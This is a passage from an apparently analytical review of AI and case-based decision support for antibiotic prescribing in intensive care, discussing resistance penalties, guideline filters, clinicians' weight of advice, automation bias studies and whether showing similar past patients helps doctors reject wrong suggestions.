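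A doctor may reasonably object to any penalty. Patients in intensive care are often unconscious, have not agreed to take a risk for strangers and expect the doctor to act in their interest. The harm from one extra course of meropenem is uncertain, while an organism the treatment misses can kill within days.

However, patients who arrive next month depend just as much on doctors' restraint today, and nobody at the bedside represents their interests. Lee and Liu cite a game-theoretic study which concluded that rational doctors will keep prescribing antibiotics, despite the resistance this creates, unless their incentives change.

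The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because some of the harm falls on the patient who takes the drug. Talianu and colleagues list kidney damage, *C. difficile* infection and possibly worse clinical outcomes among the risks of overusing broad drugs. A patient who spends weeks in intensive care may also later develop an infection with the resistant bacteria. A doctor who rejects trade-offs between patients could still accept a penalty that reflected only these harms, because it would not sacrifice the patient's interests for anyone else's.

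*Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* describes a practical method that can help a hospital choose a figure. The paper points out that traditional evaluations miss many benefits of better antibiotic use, including its potential effect on resistance. It proposes calculating how much resistance would have to cost for a stewardship measure to be worthwhile, then judging whether the true cost is probably higher. In the invented example, instead of setting an exact penalty, a stewardship committee would only have to judge whether the right figure probably lies between 0.016 and 0.06.

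The other method starts from a decision that doctors find sensible and works backwards. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, a 2018 study from a children's hospital in Cambodia, predicted the chance that ceftriaxone would fail. If doctors switched to a second-line drug, typically a carbapenem, whenever that chance exceeded 21%, they would catch all 15 resistant infections in the test data but also give the drug unnecessarily to 14 of the 33 children whose infections ceftriaxone could treat.

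A doctor who is undecided at 21% is weighing a 21% chance of undertreatment against a 79% chance of overtreatment. Since 79 divided by 21 is about four, this doctor regards one missed resistant infection as about as bad as four unnecessary courses of the second-line drug. People can debate that ratio more easily than a penalty of 0.03. Whichever form a hospital uses, the committee should publish the figure, because otherwise the software could apply a hidden trade-off that nobody had agreed to.

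A penalty can also be too high. Lee and Liu simulated a ward of 200 patients over 30 days and trained software to choose among three imaginary drugs, penalizing it for resistance. In the main version, an average of 48% of each patient's bacteria were resistant at the end, compared with 63% when the software chose at random. The trained software also cured more patients, 48% against 33%, and used the broad drug more often.

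When Lee and Liu raised the penalty to the highest level they tested, the software almost stopped using the broad drug. Resistance was higher at that level than at the lower settings, and fewer infections were cured. They suggest that patients with severe infections may have stayed infectious for longer without an effective drug. This was a simulation, and the result depends partly on its assumption that the broad drug was the best of the three at killing resistant bacteria. The results for each setting also came from a single trained version of the software. Still, their explanation is a plausible reason why avoiding broad drugs too strictly could harm both present and future patients.

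### An "ideal" case base and guideline filters

Designers could keep bad prescriptions out of the case base instead of correcting for them. When Hernandez and colleagues developed EPIC IMPOC, the infection specialists wanted an "ideal" case base, in which every patient had the best treatment according to guidelines and expert opinion. The software would then pass on the specialists' knowledge to everyone else.

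The developers rejected the idea for two main reasons. Writing a case for every possible situation would take too long and could probably never be finished, particularly because many hospital infections occur in people already weakened by surgery, cancer or another serious illness. Doctors would also keep treating patients in ways that differed from the guidelines, and adding those patients' cases to the case base would change the recommendations.

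The second objection applies only if the tool stores new cases automatically. Specialists could approve each case first, or keep the ideal cases separate from the real ones, though someone would have to update the ideal cases whenever resistance or guidelines changed. The first objection is harder to answer. A case base made entirely from guidelines just stores the guidelines in another form, and it will be weakest for unusual patients, who are the best reason to consult past cases. Rawson later tried a similar case base on general wards, with prototypes written from hospital policy, and the tool did worse than the doctors. The software's poorly chosen weights may partly explain this result.

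With a guideline filter, the software still searches real cases, then checks the result against a short list of rules. For example, it could hold back a suggestion of meropenem unless the patient carries a resistant organism or has another recognised risk. The designers would need to write a few dozen rules instead of thousands of cases, and a doctor could read them.

Evidence from other kinds of decision support is encouraging. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, a 2025 review, found that such software was associated with better adherence to guidelines (odds ratio 1.75, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 2.43). Coverage of the infecting organism did not differ significantly with and without the software (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.63). Most of the evidence on coverage and adherence had a serious risk of bias.

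The review also found a consistent fall in the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics, based partly on two large randomised trials with a low risk of bias. Both trials tested a prompt, much like a filter, that appeared when a doctor was about to order an extended-spectrum drug for a patient at low risk of a multidrug-resistant infection. The patients were not critically ill, so the same prompt might be less safe or less persuasive in intensive care.

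### Forecasting the patient instead of the prescription

Instead of learning from prescriptions, Ross and colleagues' software predicts how a patient's heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure and temperature will develop over the next 12 hours. It generates many possible forecasts for each patient and calculates the share in which all five measurements stay within the limits set by clinical criteria. It lists the patients with the highest share first, and doctors review the list and decide whether oral treatment is suitable.

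If most doctors switch patients two days late, this software does not learn the delay, because it isn't given the times of those switches. When guidelines change, staff can adjust the limits without retraining the model. They can also leave a misleading measurement out of the calculation, such as the breathing rate of a patient on a ventilator, which the machine can keep normal while the patient is still very ill.

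Ross and colleagues tested the method on records from 6,333 intensive care admissions in Boston and 10,584 admissions to a London hospital group. In London, 88% of patients in the top five of each day's list remained stable, compared with 40% of patients overall. In intensive care, the figures were 40% and 12%. The list was therefore much better than random selection, but three of the top five intensive care patients on a typical list would not have met the criteria.

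Models that predicted readiness directly, without forecasting each measurement, ranked patients about as well. But a doctor can inspect the forecasts and see, for example, that the software predicts a patient's temperature will stay normal.

The method's forecasts come from patients who were mostly receiving intravenous treatment, so they do not prove that a patient would stay stable after switching to oral treatment. Some of the patients may never have had a bacterial infection, and for them the better question would be whether to stop antibiotics. Nobody has yet tested the software in practice. It also does not choose the first drug, a choice that depends more on the likely bacteria than on whether the patient is improving.

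Case-based tools could also use past patients to predict how a new patient's condition will change. ICONS already compared a patient's kidney function with that of earlier patients and showed how theirs changed over the next three days. A modern tool could do the same with temperature and blood pressure, then apply current guidelines to the likely course. The doctor would still see similar patients, but the software would no longer treat the timing of their doctors' decisions as an example to follow.

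### When the narrow drug is the greater danger

In septic shock, there may be no time to correct the mistake if a drug misses the organism. The invented example counts every uncovered infection as one failure, whether the patient has a mild fever or failing circulation. If designers count a missed organism in shock as twice as bad and the chance of infection stays at 40%, the narrow drug beats the broad one only when the penalty exceeds 0.032, so a penalty of 0.03 would favour the broad drug. A tool that uses one penalty and one definition of failure for all patients could therefore recommend the narrow drug to someone for whom the risk is too high.

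Predictions of resistance may also miss most of the patients with bloodstream infections who could safely take a narrower drug. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which uses machine learning rather than case retrieval to predict resistance before culture results arrive, looked for a cut-off at which at least 95% of the results marked as suitable for a narrower drug were susceptible to it. For ceftriaxone, this identified 55% of the susceptible results in urine samples from hospital inpatients, but only 11% in blood cultures. For gentamicin, the figures were 5% in urine and 28% in blood.

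A second cut-off, for recommending broader treatment, would have flagged 60% of the ceftriaxone-resistant results in urine and 46% in blood. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same data they tested them on, so the cut-offs could perform worse on new patients.

Some tools have still narrowed antibiotic choices in serious infections without leaving more patients inadequately treated. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, a 2025 review, describes a tool for bloodstream infections with Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli*. The tool used each patient's data and earlier cultures, and allowed a narrower drug in 78% of cases while reducing inadequate treatment. The results varied with the probability of success it required before suggesting a drug.

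A case-based tool for intensive care could reduce the danger by changing the penalty for broad antibiotics over time. For the first dose in septic shock, it could apply no penalty and rank treatments by how well they cover the likely bacteria. Two or three days later, once the laboratory has identified the organism and the drugs that work against it, the tool could apply the full penalty and suggest the narrowest drug that the results support.

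## How much weight do clinicians give a machine's suggestion?

Even a tool that balances breadth against risk well can help patients only if doctors act on its suggestions, but a doctor who accepts every suggestion will also accept the bad ones. Nobody appears to have measured how much weight intensive care doctors give to suggestions from a case-based antibiotic tool. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other AI, most of them on fluids and blood pressure drugs in intensive care and one on antibiotics in other wards.

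### Weight of advice

Weight of advice is the usual measure of influence. A person gives a first answer, sees some advice and then gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Suppose a doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml an hour, the software recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight the doctor gave the advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.5. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

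The formula divides by the distance because people tend to change their decision more when the advice is further from their own view. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) reports this pattern in cancer treatment decisions, with correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. A change of 50 ml an hour is half the distance if the advice was 100 ml an hour away, but a tenth if it was 500 away.

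The measure works badly when the first answer is already close to the advice. If the doctor plans 198 ml, the advice is 200 ml and the doctor settles on 190 ml for an unrelated reason, the weight is −4. Researchers therefore often leave out cases where the gap is small and limit the results to between 0 and 1.

Measured reliance on advice also depends on the method of averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment outside medicine, calculated reliance in two ways from the same answers. The average weight of advice was 0.44 for a human expert, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.38 for a company's AI. A second method, which gave more influence to rounds with large gaps, produced 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the other two, though the margins of error for the two AIs overlapped widely.

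An average can also hide differences between doctors. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from doctors who all move halfway toward the software's suggestion, or from a group in which half copy it and half ignore it. The second group is more worrying if the software makes a serious mistake.

### When the advice is a drug

A doctor cannot choose a drug halfway between co-amoxiclav and meropenem, but researchers could apply the formula to drugs' scores on the Antimicrobial Spectrum Index. A doctor who first chose a drug scoring 10, was advised to use one scoring 4, and then switched to one scoring 7 would have a weight of 0.5. But a doctor who rejected the suggested drug and picked a different one with the same score would have a weight of 1.

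A simpler measure is the share of disagreements in which the doctor switches to the tool's advice. If a doctor and a tool initially disagree about 40 of 100 patients, and the doctor adopts the tool's drug for 10 of those 40, the share is 25%. The other 60 patients do not count, because the doctor had already chosen the same drug.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images by clinicians, who initially disagreed with the AI in 499 and switched to its diagnosis in 395 of those (79%). Professors switched in 66% of their disagreements, senior trainees in 84% and junior trainees in 80%. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians switched and 32% of those where they did not. Ear images have a correct diagnosis to check against, whereas a doctor choosing a first antibiotic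 often never learns what the best choice was.

Agreement between doctors and software does not show how much the software influenced the doctors. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* reports that in Lima, an antibiotic tool's first recommendation for bloodstream infections matched physicians' decisions 75% of the time, and at least one of its options matched 96% of the time. These figures do not separate doctors who would have chosen the same drug anyway from any who changed their minds. The 90% match in the Hammersmith trial of Imperial's case-based tool has the same limitation.

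### Too much trust and too little

Giving a machine's suggestion a lot of weight is good when it is better than the doctor's own plan and bad when it is worse. Automation bias means accepting a suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. The opposite error, undue dismissal, means rejecting advice that would have helped the patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

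Training in AI may not be enough to keep physicians from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct answers.

Both experiments concerned diagnosis. Treatment in intensive care is harder to study because experienced doctors often disagree about the right answer.

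### Doses from colleagues and doses from software

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to treat patients with sepsis on a computer. For each patient, the doctor chose an hourly dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each doctor saw 16 patients, the first four for practice, and worked under four conditions:

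- the patient's data alone
- the data and a graph of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and a dose suggested by the AI Clinician, software trained on 17,083 past intensive care patients
- the suggested dose and the five patient facts that best explained how the software had classified the patient

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses. These are the average differences from the doses chosen with the data alone:

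| Information added | Fluid (ml/h) | p-value | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no clear difference. Doctors' doses shifted by 70 ml after they saw a graph of colleagues' doses, but this was not statistically significant. The researchers counted increases and decreases alike, so ordinary variation between doctors would produce a shift even if the graph had no effect.

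The graph of colleagues' doses was the closest of the four conditions to a case-based display because it showed how doctors had treated similar patients. Unlike the graph, a case-based tool such as EPIC IMPOC shows who the similar patients were and whether they recovered.

The experiment does not establish that doctors trust software more than colleagues. Nagendran and colleagues compared each condition with the data alone and did not report a direct test of the two sources against each other. The 20 ml difference is small compared with standard deviations of more than 80 ml. The software also gave a single number, while the graph gave a range, so a doctor whose plan was already within that range had little reason to change it.

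The results also don't include how far each source's dose was from what the doctors would have given on their own, so the size of a shift isn't enough to tell how much weight they gave that source. If, hypothetically, colleagues' typical dose was 100 ml away and the AI's was 300 ml away, shifts of 70 ml toward colleagues and 90 ml toward the AI would correspond to weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and colleagues would have had more influence.

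Doctors who found the explanations useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely, so a survey of users may be a poor guide to how much a tool influences them. The suggestions also did not always make prescribing more uniform, as doctors' doses varied less when the suggested dose was lower than their usual practice but more when it was higher.

### Advice based on 100 similar patients

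A later experiment used advice that was much closer to case-based reasoning. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested software that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by the fluids and vasopressors they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The doctors saw the recommendation and a note that it was based on 100 similar patients, but they didn't see the individual cases.

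The 228 participants were critical care physicians in the United States. Each decided how to treat four to six patients with complicated sepsis and received no advice for one of those patients. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the software's output. Some participants saw several options to consider or avoid, but the clearest results come from those who saw a single recommended treatment.

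These doctors chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions made with the software's advice, compared with 8.0% of those made without it. The advice therefore changed their choice in about 19% of decisions, and in the other decisions that matched the recommendation they would probably have chosen the same treatment anyway. The increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or poor, which suggests some automation bias.

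However, doctors may also have used poor recommendations as a starting point. When the advice was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this difference could be due to chance. For example, a doctor might accept the advice on fluid but change the vasopressor. This would count as a rejection in a study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice.

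Doctors with a recommendation chose one of the best-rated treatments in 56.3% of decisions. Had they always followed the software, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Doctors without advice did so in 47.1%, a difference from the advised group that was not statistically significant. The doctors therefore avoided much of the harm from weak advice, but the experiment did not establish that the advice helped them. One participant described feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and spent more time thinking about the patient as a result.

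An interview study also suggests that colleagues' past choices have more influence than the 2023 result implies. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 doctors training in intensive care as they thought aloud about four sepsis patients. Some displays showed how often earlier doctors had given each treatment to similar patients. Four times, a participant gave up a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it. One remarked that "pretty much nobody did that". Others were reassured to find that their plan was common.

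Some participants instead dismissed what most earlier doctors had done. One thought those doctors had felt pressure to act when waiting would have been better. The study was too small to estimate how often each reaction occurs, but a doctor looking at similar patients on a case-based antibiotic tool could react in any of these ways.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would notice dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Each examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation and then chose again.

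The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the dose of at least one treatment was far too high or too low. The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Across 228 trials, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stops, assuming the colleague would have rejected the advice. Doctors failed to stop 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in 6 of those 13 trials they did not ask for help either.

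Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, since the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. But it could make a good tool much less useful. Real software would presumably give unsafe advice far less often than one time in three. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. They might also check less carefully if they almost never saw an unsafe recommendation.

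Doctors who refused the advice were sometimes still influenced by it. Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. On average, they changed vasopressor doses by 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but they changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

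A recommendation can affect treatment even when a doctor gives it little weight. For example, a doctor might plan a vasopressor dose of 0.20, see a recommendation of 1.00, reject it as dangerous and settle on 0.28. The doctor has moved only a tenth of the way towards the recommendation, a weight of 0.1, but the patient receives 40% more of the drug than first planned.

Junior doctors, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. (These two figures cannot average to the 83% reported for everyone, so at least one is slightly off.) Juniors asked for a second opinion more often, at 70% against 28% for seniors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

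Asking for help had no downside in the simulation, but on a real night shift it can mean waking a consultant, which the trainees interviewed by Pandolfo and colleagues were reluctant to do. The good result for juniors may therefore depend on having a senior doctor who is easy to reach.

The researchers also tested whether pressure from a colleague would change the doctors' decisions. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors did not change their minds. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it.

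The doctors had no time limit and took roughly seven minutes per patient. Research in pathology suggests that time pressure could have made the results worse. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) tested 28 experts and reports that, when they abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice, time pressure moved them closer to that advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports that participants gave advice more weight under time pressure, although automation bias was not their main bias. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their deliberately extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice.

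### Switching from a drip to tablets

The most relevant experiment on antibiotics took place outside intensive care. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 42 British clinicians 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and asked whether each patient could switch to oral treatment. The clinicians came from 23 hospitals, and a third specialised in infectious diseases. They had the usual information for every case, including a national checklist for switching, and also saw the software's recommendation for some cases.

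Most decisions were much the same with or without the software. When the researchers had deliberately made the AI wrong, clinicians often kept to their own decision. Clinicians opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of the cases where they were available. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary by the research network behind the study, interprets the results as challenging concerns about automation bias.

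Where the software made a statistically significant difference, it discouraged switching to oral treatment. The odds of choosing oral treatment were about 87% lower with the software (published odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). That seems like a very large effect for a tool that left most decisions unchanged.

The likely explanation is that the odds ratio comes from a single case. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports that the clearest change occurred in one case, where most clinicians with the usual information chose to switch and most of those with the software did not. The following table is a reconstruction, not published data:

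| | Switched | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Usual information | 15 | 6 |
| With the software | 5 | 16 |

These numbers reproduce the odds ratio, its confidence interval and both published p-values. If the table is right, the odds ratio describes 42 decisions about one patient, not the 504 decisions in the whole experiment. The article reports that the odds of switching were also lower across all 504, but does not give the effect size.

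The software's influence is also hard to attribute to AI, because clinicians saw the AI's recommendation beside one from a program that applied guidelines. In the case with the clearest change, both recommendations were against switching, so the guideline program may have influenced clinicians more than the AI did.

Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Some may not have noticed its influence, but many were probably right, since most decisions did not change.

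### Sound judgement or a preference for caution

Clinicians ignored wrong advice but accepted advice not to switch. They may have judged each recommendation on its merits, or they may have accepted advice that supported the cautious choice and resisted advice that did not. In interviews for the same study, clinicians said that caution and resistance to change influenced prescribing.

The case with the clearest change fits both explanations, because the advice was cautious and also matched the answer the researchers counted as correct. Only two kinds of case can tell the explanations apart:

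| Advice | A clinician with sound judgement | A clinician who prefers caution |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the drip, correctly | Follows | Follows |
| Stay on the drip, wrongly | Rejects | Follows |
| Switch to tablets, correctly | Follows | Rejects |
| Switch to tablets, wrongly | Rejects | Rejects |

The "correct" answer for that case was what the patient's doctors had done, and doctors often switch late. If they switched this patient too late, the software led clinicians to repeat the delay. Ross and colleagues note that switching from a drip on time can shorten hospital stays and reduce bloodstream infections from the lines that deliver the drugs.

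Other evidence suggests that intensive care doctors are cautious about such suggestions. In the VAPrapid2 trial, they seldom followed advice to consider stopping antibiotics. The pattern may extend beyond hospitals. The University of Oxford's *International trial finds rapid diagnostic testing alone does not reduce antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports a similar result for respiratory infections in primary care.

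Doctors sometimes accept advice to prescribe more narrowly. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* reports that in two large trials of ordering prompts outside intensive care, days of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, with no significant difference in safety outcomes. The prompts applied only to low-risk patients, so doctors had less to fear from a narrower drug.

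Clinicians' preference for caution is therefore not fixed, but it is probably stronger in intensive care, where a missed infection can kill within hours. The oral-switch experiment is too limited to rule this out. If intensive care doctors followed a tool's advice only when it was cautious, the tool would do little to reduce overprescription.

### Which antibiotic suggestions seemed plausible

Interviews about KINBIOTICS, the trained German predictor for sepsis, give some idea of how intensive care doctors judge antibiotic suggestions. In late 2023, Düvel and colleagues showed the pilot version to doctors in 19 individual interviews, then held 3 group interviews. Each doctor judged the software's suggestions for the same five patients, first for initial treatment and then for a possible change once laboratory results were available.

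| Patient | Agreed with first suggestion | Agreed with later suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 1 of 19 |
| 3 | 3 of 19 | 2 of 18 |
| 4 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| 5 | 13 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Düvel and colleagues write that most doctors agreed with the suggestions in each case, but their counts contradict this for patients 2 and 3. Overall, doctors agreed with 62% of the first suggestions and 46% of the later ones. Laboratory results may have made the mistakes easier to spot, because a doctor who knows the organism can check whether the drug is right for it.

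The software often suggested piperacillin-tazobactam, the most common drug in its training data. One doctor considered it far-fetched as a first choice for a newly admitted patient who had not yet had antibiotics. Another hesitated to start such a broad-spectrum drug when the patient's procalcitonin was normal. A third called it "an absolute no-go" for *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. Doctors also found suggestions hard to judge when the screen left out information they wanted, such as procalcitonin.

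More experienced doctors were more confident in accepting or rejecting a suggestion, while younger ones tended to agree with it. That could be automation bias, but the younger doctors may simply have preferred the same standard drug. Nobody recorded what the doctors would have prescribed before they saw the suggestion, so it is unclear from the interviews which explanation is right. The interviewers had also warned everyone that the pilot was probably unreliable, which may have made the doctors more critical of it than they would be of a finished product.

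Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians often seemed to gain less from AI than others, though the results were inconsistent.

The German doctors also expected to spend extra time documenting and justifying their decision whenever they departed from the software's recommendation. This extra work could increase a tool's influence without making anyone trust it more. At the end of a long shift, a doctor who slightly prefers a narrower drug may accept the software's suggestion of piperacillin-tazobactam because accepting it requires no explanation. The doctor may also worry about how a written refusal would look if the patient died.

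### What carries over to case-based antibiotic advice

Some of these findings probably apply to a case-based antibiotic tool, because the sepsis experiments involved the same kinds of doctor and patient. Doctors are likely to treat the tool's suggestion as one more piece of evidence and to adapt it. They might accept meropenem but plan to review it after two days, or prescribe only one drug from a suggested combination. A trial of the tool would need to record these changes as well as outright acceptance and refusal.

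Doctors in the simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but that figure is a poor guide to how many bad antibiotic suggestions they would catch. An extreme vasopressor dose looks wrong to anyone who knows the normal range. Piperacillin-tazobactam looks reasonable for most ventilated patients with a fever, and it may be wrong only because a particular patient carries an undetected resistant organism. Unnecessary meropenem looks even less alarming, since it will probably cover whatever the cultures grow.

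Doctors also get slower feedback on antibiotics than on vasopressors. A change in vasopressor dose affects blood pressure within minutes, so a doctor can correct a mistake and learn whether the software's advice tends to work. An antibiotic may take days to show an effect, and a patient who recovers may not have needed it. Doctors could therefore use a case-based tool for months without learning how much to trust it.

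How much weight clinicians give a suggestion may depend most on whether it is for a narrower or a broader drug. Imperial's case-based tool usually suggested narrower drugs than doctors had prescribed, which is the advice intensive care doctors seem least willing to take. Suppose it suggests a narrower drug than the doctor planned for 40 of 100 patients and a broader one for 20. If doctors accept 20% of the narrower suggestions and 60% of the broader ones, 8 patients will receive a narrower drug than planned and 12 a broader one. The tool would then broaden prescribing overall, even though most of the changes it suggested were to narrower drugs.

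## Does seeing similar past patients help a doctor reject a wrong suggestion?

A suggestion of piperacillin-tazobactam or meropenem rarely looks wrong by itself, so a doctor may need more than the drug's name to notice a mistake. A case-based tool can justify its suggestion by showing the similar past cases behind it, which is called an example-based explanation. Suppose the tool suggests meropenem for the man on the ventilator. If the doctor opens the three closest cases and finds that all three patients had abdominal infections, the doctor has a good reason to reject the suggestion.

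The argument for showing doctors similar past patients has three premises: doctors already reason from past cases, they can check a retrieved case against their own patient, and a visible mismatch between the two reveals bad advice.

### Whose idea of similarity?

Psychologists have good grounds for thinking doctors reason from cases. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the theory that experienced clinicians carry "illness scripts", mental summaries of how a disease usually presents, and match patients to them. They also describe the recognition-primed decision model, in which experts recognise a familiar pattern and then consider possible plans one at a time. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts often combined several kinds of reasons when explaining a diagnosis, such as listing supporting symptoms and noting that the patient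 was a good prototype of the disease.

But doctors may not want software to explain itself the way they explain their own reasoning. The same experts often justified a diagnosis by ruling out others, yet gave low scores to explanations of that kind.

A more serious objection is that a case-based tool selects similar patients using a formula whose weights the doctor may never see. By contrast, a doctor who remembers a past patient usually has some idea why that patient came to mind. The early Imperial version relied so heavily on lactate that its closest cases could be patients who were equally ill but had quite different infections.

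Some systems have no list of weights to show. For their study of sepsis treatment, Sivaraman and colleagues used the records of half of 30,398 intensive care patients to train a neural network to reconstruct original records from corrupted ones. The software treats two patients as similar if the network represents them in a similar way, rather than using weights that someone chose for factors such as kidney function.

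Other similarities between patients are never recorded. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians stressed that it is important to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Two patients could match on every recorded value even though one looks much sicker.

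### The cost of checking

A doctor can check a past patient's infected organ, organism, drug and outcome without understanding how the software works. The Bristol staff seemed to want this kind of evidence. They preferred a system that presented "options available to you" over one that told them what to do, and one doctor wanted the system to show the data and "then let me make that decision".

They also wanted a basic summary with more detail on request, inside a system they already used. One doctor said anything requiring multiple clicks would be a distraction. EPIC IMPOC does not fit these preferences well because it gives doctors a lot to read.

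Showing the similar cases only when a doctor presses a button saves time, but doctors may not press it. In the oral-switch experiment, clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time when they were available. A doctor who sees that five similar cases exist, but does not read them, may feel reassured without having checked anything.

Another concern raised in Bristol was that seeing three options might stop a doctor from thinking of a fourth. A case-based display could have this effect because it shows only treatments that earlier doctors chose. The Bristol views came from seven people at one hospital, none of them a consultant, in sessions of about 35 minutes.

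### When a mismatch is visible

An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice only if it looks less convincing when the advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a user study that included clinical experts, found that explanations were more useful when their quality matched the correctness of the advice. Text explanations shown alone led to severe overreliance.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes a similar point about retrieved evidence, though that evidence was citations rather than past patients. In 736 decisions by 46 physicians, help from a language model that looked up sources raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had first answered incorrectly. But how safe the help was also depended on whether the evidence really supported the recommendation.

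The three abdominal infections pass this test because they make the meropenem suggestion look doubtful. Many other antibiotic mistakes would not look doubtful beside similar past cases. If the man carries an undetected resistant strain of *Pseudomonas*, piperacillin-tazobactam will fail even if the five closest patients match him in every recorded respect and all recovered on it. If he has no infection, past patients who recovered on unnecessary antibiotics will make treatment look like a good idea.

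Developers could measure this problem with old records before any doctor uses the tool. They would check how similar the past cases behind each suggestion look to the new patient, then compare suggestions that covered the organism with those that missed it. If the cases look equally similar in both groups, they will give doctors little help in spotting a wrong suggestion.

A display can also make mismatches easier to see. Sivaraman and colleagues tested one display that listed how a patient most resembled the 100 closest past patients and how the patient differed from them. The differences influenced doctors, but the researchers saw no sign that the resemblances did. For one woman, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed no current valve problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent extra time examining the evidence on her heart and decided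 that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

The software would have suggested the opposite of what those four doctors decided. This is a small but encouraging example of doctors using information about similar patients to reason independently of the software's advice.

### Five survivors out of five

Doctors can also give too much weight to a few past patients, because a graph of a falling temperature followed by a discharge home is easier to remember than the uncertainty of drawing conclusions from so few cases.

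Suppose the five closest patients all received piperacillin-tazobactam and survived. If the true survival rate for such patients is *p*, the chance that all five survive is *p*⁵. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

**p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48**

Five survivors out of five are therefore compatible with a true survival rate as low as about 48%. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

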